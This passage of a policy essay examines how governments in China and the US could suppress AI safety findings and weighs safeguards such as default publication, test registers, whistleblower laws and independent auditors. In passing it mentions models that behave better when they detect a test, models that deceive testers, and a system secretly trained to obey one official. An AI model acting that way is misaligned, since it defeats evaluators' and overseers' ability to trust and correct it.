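If Alibaba Cloud had reported the flaw within two days, the ministry would have known about it ten days before the patch. The ministry could have used those days to protect Chinese hospitals and banks, or an intelligence agency could have used them to break into foreign ones. Outsiders could not have known which had happened.

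The penalty was mild, with no reported fine. But Chen had done what security researchers normally recommend, and his employer was still publicly penalized for it. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the ministry first about any serious flaw, whatever the rules require.

It is unclear how far the rules apply to AI models. A notice on the investor site Webull says a research academy launched a library of flaws in AI products in December 2025, under the industry ministry's guidance. A trick that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent might count as such a flaw. If officials also treated a model's tendency to behave better in tests as a vulnerability, the ban on publishing unfixed vulnerabilities could keep the finding secret indefinitely, since there may be no fix.

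### The review of COVID-19 papers

In spring 2020 China imposed prepublication review on research into the origin of the COVID-19 virus. CNN reported that April that a university's academic committee, the education ministry and a task force under the cabinet all had to approve these papers before they could be submitted to a journal. Other papers on the disease needed only the university's approval. CNN based its report on a government directive and on notices that two universities had posted online and then removed. In December the Associated Press described internal documents that required the task force's approval before anyone published coronavirus data or research.

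A government could have good reasons for extra review in a pandemic, because researchers around the world were rushing out weak papers and a false claim about a virus can cause panic. But checking a paper's quality does not take a cabinet task force, and weak papers on treatments could do at least as much harm as those on origins. The origin was the question most likely to embarrass Beijing. Officials did not wait for careful evidence when the blame fell elsewhere. In March, a foreign ministry spokesman had publicly suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan.

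The universities made the problem worse by removing the notices, because readers who did not know about the review could not take it into account. The number of papers the task force stopped is unknown, as is the number that researchers never wrote.

### Limits on travel

China restricted the movement of security researchers before it restricted AI staff. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the police ministry stopped them in 2017 from attending foreign hacking contests, where they had earned large sums by demonstrating software flaws. China then held its own contest, the Tianfu Cup. Leaked messages from the Chinese security firm i-Soon later mentioned a request to the police ministry for flaws found there, according to Insurance Journal (2025). An Atlantic Council researcher who studied the leak thought the contest was probably supplying the ministry with flaws.

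In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing important AI work at private companies in China needed official approval to go abroad. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) notes that Beijing had long held the passports of academics, public employees and state company executives, but had not previously reached so far into the private sector. Some researchers had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. All of this relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. There is stronger evidence for new rules on foreign investment, in force since July, because the government published them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* explains that these rules limit how companies send technical staff abroad.

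The travel controls are reportedly meant to protect trade secrets. They apply to people because of their jobs, regardless of what they have published, so they are not punishments for safety findings. But a researcher who needs permission for every trip has a reason to avoid annoying the people who grant it, and has fewer chances to describe a worrying result to a foreign colleague in private.

### What Chinese groups publish

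Despite these controls, Chinese groups, including institutions close to the state, publish a good deal about the dangers of AI. In February 2026, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory issued a new version of its risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). For the 2025 edition, the laboratory tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and concluded that none had crossed its red lines.

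Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a public monitor of frontier models. In August 2026 its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In September the newsletter described a warning from China's AI regulator about losing control of AI systems.

Chinese researchers also publish flaws in particular products. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular in China, a team from two universities and the industry ministry's research academy published a vulnerability in it together with a patch, according to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China. The 2021 rules allow this kind of disclosure.

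Five of the 14 steering committee members for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international research agenda, came from Chinese organisations, including the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Members took part as individuals, so their involvement doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

China also has a counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how leading Chinese experts set it up. They judge that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that its influence at home was still uncertain. That motive would give the government a reason to let the association's members publish, since foreigners would not take an institute seriously if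 it published nothing.

This record is good evidence that a party-state can tolerate alarming research about AI, but weaker evidence that researchers are free to publish what they find. Beijing has itself warned about losing control of AI, so a paper on the subject supports official policy. A harder test would be whether researchers could publish a finding that a model the party had promoted gave dangerous advice to hospitals, or that a police system accused the wrong people.

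### Proposals for a single American project

Some Americans want their own government to direct the development of the most capable AI systems. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and AI companies to join through something like defence contracts. He thought start-ups could not protect such powerful technology from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it.

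That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar idea its leading recommendation to Congress. It called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It proposed long contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies and priority access to supplies. The recommendation did not cover who would lead the programme or what it would publish.

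Congress has not created a national AI project, and the Trump administration has so far relied more on the companies to supervise themselves. The companies have now set deadlines for carrying out the September 2026 accord, with internal teams and outside auditors due by the end of the year and a meeting of the oversight committee by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

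In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit research group, tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they thought the overall case was very unclear. They also considered security and races between developers. All three issues also affect what would happen to safety findings.

The security argument for a national project is that a foreign state can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or the ideas behind it, and that companies can't stop a determined intelligence service on their own. One well-guarded site has fewer entry points to watch than five companies do, but it is a more valuable target, and Klaus Fuchs got atomic bomb secrets out of a heavily guarded laboratory. The government could also impose stricter security on several companies without merging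 them.

A national AI project would improve security partly by restricting publication. A detailed account of why a model deceives its testers may reveal how its developers trained it, so security officers would have a sincere reason to classify the account. The project would also need staff with clearances, which would exclude many of the foreigners who now do AI safety research. The government could revoke the clearance of any researcher who remained, and so end that person's career.

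Coordination is a better argument for a single project. A company that stops work after a bad test result may lose its lead to a rival that carries on. Suppose five developers independently find the same danger, and each has a 10% chance of going ahead anyway. The chance that at least one does is 41%. A single project with the same 10% chance would be much safer, and would remain safer unless political pressure raised that chance above 41%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out other countries. As Hadshar and Davidson point out, a single American project might lead China to speed up its own.

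The benefits of coordination depend heavily on appointments. When several companies develop AI, any reckless director can endanger the public, but no single appointment decides everything. Under a single project, whoever appoints the director effectively decides how much evidence of danger is enough to stop. A president who has promised to win a race would be tempted to choose someone who would require a lot of evidence.

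One argument against a single national project is that it would concentrate power. If one project had by far the most capable system, the few people in charge of it might be able to outwit or threaten everyone else, including the legislators meant to oversee them. They would also control the research most likely to expose an abuse. For example, a tester might find that someone had secretly trained the system to obey one official over the law. At a private company, she could resign and join a competitor willing to hear her general concerns. If there were only a national project, she would have no competitor to join, and telling a journalist might be a crime.

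Supporters of a single national project can reply that private companies concentrate power too, and that a president at least answers to voters and courts. This is fair, but voters can't judge a project whose results are secret. The case for such a project is therefore much stronger if Congress and some outside scientists can see its safety findings.

An alliance would add another authority that could block publication. Aschenbrenner suggested that the United States could work with close allies under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to pass information about the project to third parties without the other's consent. Under a similar clause, UK AISI might need the US government's permission to publish a finding about a shared model, which would remove one of the main advantages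 of having two institutes.

### Contractor-run laboratories

The US government could direct AI companies without owning them, as its nuclear weapons laboratories show. It owns the sites at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, but private contractors run them and employ most of the staff. Triad National Security, a company formed by two universities and the research nonprofit Battelle, has run Los Alamos since 2018. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell runs Sandia.

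Physicists at Los Alamos are formally private employees, like engineers at Anthropic, but the Department of Energy pays for nearly all the laboratory's work and decides who gets a clearance. Staff must submit writing that might contain secrets for review. The contractor that runs the laboratory picks the director, subject to the department's approval, and the department can give the contract to someone else. The University of California had run Los Alamos alone since the Second World War, but after a series of security and management failures the department opened the contract to competition, and a new consortium took over in 2006.

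James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, wrote an article in favour of eliminating nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers cleared it, but after a journal published it in 2013, laboratory officials decided that it contained classified information. Doyle lost his job the following year. The laboratory said that this was part of a round of layoffs and unrelated to the article, while Doyle believed it was retaliation. If it was a punishment, the government could impose it without dismissing him itself, because a contractor employed him.

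Contractor-run laboratories can also have stronger protection for internal warnings than CAISI has. Each year the heads of the three weapons laboratories must report on whether the nuclear stockpile is safe and reliable. By law, the energy and defence secretaries must pass those reports unchanged to the president, who must forward them to Congress. The public sees little of this, but a secretary can't lawfully remove a warning before it reaches the president and Congress.

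A national AI project would probably be run by contractors, like Los Alamos, rather than by a government department. The companies already have the staff and the computers, and both Aschenbrenner and the commission expected the government to work through contracts. People could therefore still call the laboratories private long after the government had gained control of publication, appointments and clearances.

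### Public shares in AI companies

The most prominent proposals in 2026 were for the government to own part of the big AI companies. *Automatic for the people?* (Dolan) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take 50% of these companies and hold the shares in a public fund. The fund would give the public a share of the profits and a say in how the technology develops. President Trump said he would look into public stakes. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested each leading company give the government 5%, which would need approval from Congress. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part in the talks.

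Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun through government stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls. This uses the word too broadly, since a subsidy does not give a minister the right to choose a company's director. But Kalash is right that a government can gain influence in small steps, none of which looks like a takeover.

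The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. The US government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without getting a board seat (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The Chinese state got a board seat at ByteDance's subsidiary with 1%. The 5% government stake Altman proposes would leave appointments to the company, whereas Sanders's plan includes board positions (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). With half the shares and enough board seats, the government could help choose the chief executive and, through them, the head of safety research.

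Even a non-voting stake changes the government's incentives. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and CAISI finds a danger that would cut its value by 10% if disclosed. A 5% stake would lose $5 billion, about 500 times CAISI's annual appropriation, and a 50% stake would lose $50 billion. Thubron reports that critics worry the government would be both shareholder and regulator. A long-term owner has some reason to prefer an early warning to a disaster that destroys the company. But a minister who publishes the warning takes the blame for the loss immediately, and any disaster might happen after they leave office.

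The table compares four arrangements by what an authority can do in each, which may be much more than it has done so far.

| Arrangement | Publication | Appointments | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laboratory**, such as CAISI | Superiors can shelve a report without classifying it or explaining why. | The government chooses and removes the director. | The government is the employer and may also control a clearance. There are few similar jobs elsewhere. |
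| **Contractor-run laboratory**, such as Los Alamos | The government controls secret work. The contractor may hold back other work to protect its contract. | The contractor chooses the director, but the government must approve. | The contractor can dismiss staff, and the government can revoke the clearances that many of them need. |
| **Private company under state pressure**, such as Anthropic | Officials generally can't forbid publication, but they can threaten contracts or licences. The company may also suppress findings for its own reasons. | The company chooses. Officials can punish it for a choice they dislike. | The company can dismiss staff, who may join a rival. Officials can still affect visas and clearances. |
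| **Company in a party-state**, such as Alibaba | The state can demand early reports and restrict disclosure, and the company has little hope of stopping it in court. | The company usually chooses, but the state may hold a board seat or use the party committee to influence the choice. | The state can restrict travel and bar people from some posts. Moving to a domestic rival gives little protection, because the same authorities control it. |

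## Safeguards and which lever each one blocks

A safeguard against one of the three levers usually leaves a government free to use the other two. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, announces the release dates of its jobs figures well in advance, so the White House cannot hold a report back without everyone noticing. On August 1, 2025, the bureau published a weak report on schedule, with large downward revisions to earlier months. A few hours later President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. She was in the second year of a four-year term, but the law allows earlier removal.

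### Release by default

AI institutes have no such timetable, and CAISI's superiors can stop a report by not approving it. Under a default-release rule, the institute would have to publish each evaluation by a fixed deadline, say 90 days after testing ends. A named official could cut particular passages only by giving written reasons, and the rest of the report would appear with the cuts marked and the reasons attached. Officials could still withhold a working attack, but they could no longer suppress a conclusion by doing nothing.

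Written reasons also let outsiders compare decisions. If an official cuts a success rate from a report on an American model but leaves one in a report on a Chinese model, a congressional committee can ask her to explain the difference.

Officials could evade the rule. The deadline should run from the end of testing, because if it ran from the final draft, a superior could keep asking for revisions. Officials could also classify the whole report, or have testers present their results in a meeting without writing anything down. To catch this, someone outside the institute who has a security clearance, such as an inspector general, would need to see the test records and check the officials' reasons.

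California already applies part of this rule to companies. Under SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models may redact their safety publications to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must explain the cuts and keep the removed text for five years. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, proposed by House members Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would apply much the same rule nationwide. Neither measure would require CAISI to explain cuts to its own reports.

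### A public register of tests

A deadline is of little use if nobody outside the institute knows a report is due. A public register would list each test when it begins, with the model, the danger under study and the date the results are due. Outsiders could then infer much more from a missing report. No public list shows which models CAISI has tested or what became of the results.

The best evidence on registers comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Around 2000, researchers began to register trials and state in advance which outcome mattered most, so they could no longer pick the most flattering one afterwards. Registration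 plausibly explains the drop, though medicine changed in other ways too.

Registers also need enforcement. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 36% had not reported at all. The government had not fined anyone. But the researchers could count the missing results only because the trials were registered.

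A register of AI tests could identify unreleased models by code number until launch, since naming them could reveal a company's plans. An institute could still run an informal trial first and register the test only if it liked the result. Requiring an entry before the company hands over the model would make this harder, because the company would have its own record of the handover date.

### Who judges a breach of scientific integrity

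How well a scientific integrity policy works depends on who decides whether an official has broken it. In 2021 President Biden told agencies to give this job to a senior career employee. Trump's 2025 order on Gold Standard Science required agency heads to give it to a "senior appointee" of their choice, normally a political one. The appointee oversees complaints, corrections to scientific information and referrals of staff for discipline.

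A CAISI tester who thinks an appointee buried her report may therefore have to complain to another appointee under the same secretary. The order also requires scientists to be open about uncertainty. This is good practice, but an appointee could use the requirement to accuse her of understating the uncertainty in an alarming report. Supporters can reply that career officials may protect their colleagues, and that an appointee answers to an elected president.

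Even the older policies had little force. In September 2019 Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters corrected him. Their parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which like NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, then criticised the forecasters in an unsigned statement. The agency's integrity policy did not prevent this interference, but it did produce a public account of it. An independent panel found in 2020 that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the policy. He kept his job, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as the agency's permanent head.

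### Protecting the director

Congress used to forbid the president to remove the leaders of some agencies without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), on which dozens of independent agencies had relied. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that similar protections elsewhere are now in doubt. Also on June 29, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

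CAISI's director never had this protection, and the ruling makes it harder for Congress to provide it by turning CAISI into an independent commission. The Court left some room for such protection. It said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and CAISI only tests models that companies volunteer. The Court also did not rule on "inferior officers", whom a department head can appoint. In older cases, it let Congress restrict the removal of some of them. A CAISI director whom the commerce secretary appoints might qualify.

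That argument would weaken if CAISI gained real power over companies, for instance by licensing their auditors. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving CAISI that power and preventing the president from firing its director.

Congress could require the Senate to confirm the director, which would give senators some influence over the choice but could also leave the post empty for longer. It could put a board in charge and require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before the board acts. If it did, it should require the votes for withholding a report, not for publishing one, because otherwise a president could stop publication by leaving seats empty.

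Congress can also set qualifications for agency heads. Since 2006 the law has required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to know emergency management and have at least five years of executive experience. In May 2025 the administration removed the agency's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, a day after he told Congress that the agency should not be eliminated. His replacement, David Richardson, had no background in managing disasters. The requirement did not prevent Richardson's selection because he, like Hamilton, did not hold the permanent post. A qualification rule for CAISI's director would also need to cover acting directors.

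Requiring the president to give notice and reasons has not stopped removals either. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed explanation the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and fire them again.

### The bills on CAISI

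The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law as part of NIST. According to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), Obernolte introduced the bill in the House on June 18, and the Science Committee advanced it a week later. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, and CAISI's legal basis would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

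The June 16 text, before the committee considered it, would require CAISI to evaluate American frontier models as well as models from adversary countries. But under the heading "optional publication", it provides only that the director "may" publish the results. Information from a company would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and CAISI could make it public only with the company's consent. An annual report to Congress would cover the center's budget, its priorities and new capabilities that matter for security, but would not have to include each evaluation.

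Transformer argues that a law would help insulate CAISI from political influence. It would make the center harder to abolish or formally move out of NIST. The director would also get a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That might have given CAISI more say over the export controls in June 2026.

The bill would probably not have prevented the other events of 2026. The commerce secretary would still choose the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the White House could still have pushed out Collin Burns after four days. The secretary would have three months from the law's passage to appoint a director, but the bill sets no deadline for filling later vacancies. A director could publish assessments during a halt like the one in June, but probably wouldn't if it meant losing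 the job. Requiring publication by a deadline would do more to prevent another halt than anything in the bill.

Writing testing into CAISI's legal duties could still matter, because an administration could not then openly drop evaluations, though it could do them badly or withhold the results. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that he supported a law but wanted CAISI to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

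The more ambitious Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and put the center in charge of licensing independent auditors. It remained a discussion draft, which its sponsors split into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules on audits and disclosure went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors. At the end of November, the sponsors were still changing how it would affect state laws and had not released a new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In the Senate, a bipartisan bill introduced in February would also write CAISI into law.

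Obernolte had hoped to combine the House bills for a vote in December. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, and the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Protection for people who speak

Whistleblower laws are meant to protect employees from career sanctions. They can also weaken publication control, because an employee who trusts the law may report a finding that her superiors have shelved. California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and the proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act differ in whom they protect and for what. The EU act relies on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the US bill in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a House version.

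| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in companies and public bodies, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and independent contractors |
| **Which disclosures** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, weak security that could let someone steal the technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
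| **To whom** | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can investigate | The employer or a public authority, and in limited cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company who can investigate |
| **Remedy** | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law, with the employer having to justify its action | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages, through the Labor Department or a federal court |

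SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester who finds that a model behaves better when it detects a test might struggle to show a specific danger on that scale. She would have a better case under SB 53 if her company had lied about the risk in a publication the law requires. She would also have a better case under the federal bill, which sets no such minimum and would stop employers from making staff sign away these rights.

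None of the three measures fully protects outside evaluators. SB 53 does not cover a nonprofit's testers because the developer does not employ them. The federal bill might cover them if they work under contract, but an academic who tests the public version of a model has no job or contract with the developer. The EU directive covers contractors, but it leaves national rules on classified information in place.

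SB 53 does not cover CAISI's staff, and the federal bill concerns industry employers, so government testers rely mainly on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects some of the speech that *Garcetti* left unprotected. Since 2012 the act has also protected federal employees who report efforts to suppress or distort research, if they reasonably believe the suppression would break the law or create a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Burying a safety finding fits this description well. Staff of the NSA, which now runs much of the classified testing, have weaker protection under separate rules and generally have to report through official channels.

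The 1989 act sometimes protects a CAISI tester who goes to the press, but not if she discloses classified information or anything that a statute specifically forbids her to disclose. The AI Security and Innovation Act would forbid CAISI to publish a company's information without consent, so it could remove her protection for telling a journalist what she found in an unreleased model. She could still go to an inspector general.

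Enforcement is another weakness. Federal employees take their complaints to the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board, and Trump fired leaders of both in early 2025. Employees of federal contractors complain to inspectors general under a separate law, but it excludes much intelligence work. None of these laws guarantees a visa, so a foreign researcher could win her job back and still have to leave the country.

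Protecting whistleblowers may not be enough. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee was fired, left under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Employees exposed 41% of the fraud cases in health care, where the law often lets them share in the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. None of the AI laws in the table offers a reward. Paying for reports could lead employees to disclose more findings, but it could also encourage weak claims.

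### More evaluators and mandatory disclosure

If institutes in several countries test the same model, one government can't easily keep a finding secret or remove everyone who knows about it. UK AISI, whose director no American president could fire, kept publishing on American models while CAISI's assessments were on hold. In November 2024 ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Reich described its designers' choice between limiting the network to democracies and admitting any government willing to share good tests, including China's. A wider network would have more members willing to embarrass Washington, but its members would be less willing to trust one another with dangerous details.

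Foreign institutes still need access to the models, most of which American companies build. An export control like the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026 would shut out UK AISI's testers unless it exempted them.

Independent auditors would see more of what happens inside a company. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The auditor's report would have to describe any material limits on its access. Every report would go to CAISI, and state attorneys general, whom neither the company nor the White House controls, could ask for copies.

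The public would see only summaries of the audits as a group, which CAISI would publish with whatever redactions its director thought necessary for trade secrets, security or public safety. The director could also revoke an auditor's licence. A president who wanted auditors to say less might therefore start by replacing the director.

The draft requires auditors to be independent of the industry, but the company would still choose and pay its own. A field experiment on pollution suggests this could be a serious problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others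 recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

An AI regulator could also assign auditors and pay them from a shared fund. This would be harder because so few firms are qualified, and the company would still control much of what the auditors could see. Unlike a pollution auditor, who can test a factory chimney with her own instruments, an AI auditor needs the company's computers to run an unreleased model. Government testers who depend on voluntary access have the same problem.

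Mandatory disclosure reduces a company's discretion. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If officials quietly asked a company to drop such a summary, it could answer that the law requires it. But the company could still avoid a bad result by not running the test, or leave out details by citing security.

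The protection also depends on state laws remaining in force. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress adopted that version and a future administration stopped enforcing the federal rules, California's would still apply.

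### Comments without control

The International AI Safety Report shows how governments can take part in writing a scientific report without controlling the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, along with the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over the content.

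Governments have more power over the UN climate panel's reports. Their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and in 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. This process makes it harder for a government to disown the result later, but it also lets a delegation block a true sentence that it finds embarrassing.

The rules for the AI report were tested in February 2026, when the United States, according to *Time*, declined to back the final version of the second edition after commenting on drafts. The report still came out, and readers could see that the United States had withheld its support.

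The British government chose the chair, and UK AISI houses the staff who support the writers, so the state has some influence over the report's appointments. The report also mainly reviews research that others have published, so its writers cannot include a finding that an institute never released, though they could point out that an institute had stopped publishing.

### Leaks, delays and unelected experts

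Most of these safeguards give more people access to sensitive findings, which increases the risk of leaks. If many state attorneys general ask for audit reports, hackers will have many more offices to attack. Giving most of those offices only the conclusions would reduce the risk and still make a finding much harder to suppress.

Companies might also withdraw access if CAISI had to publish. Congress could make access compulsory, but after *Slaughter* that would make it harder to protect the director from removal.

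Safeguards could slow the response to a real threat. If a model could help someone attack the power grid tonight, officials should not have to wait for a board with members from both parties. A register and a publication deadline would not delay officials, who could restrict the model at once and explain the decision later. Senate confirmation and voting rules are more likely to cause delay because they can leave nobody with the authority to act. Testers facing a tight deadline might also publish a surprising result before checking it, so the rule should allow short extensions for stated technical reasons.

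The democratic argument for political control is strongest against protecting the director from removal. A director whom the president can't dismiss might waste the budget for years on the risk that interests her most. The argument is much weaker against rules that protect publication. Under those rules, a president could still choose the director, set the research agenda and reject the institute's advice, but voters would know what the institute had found.
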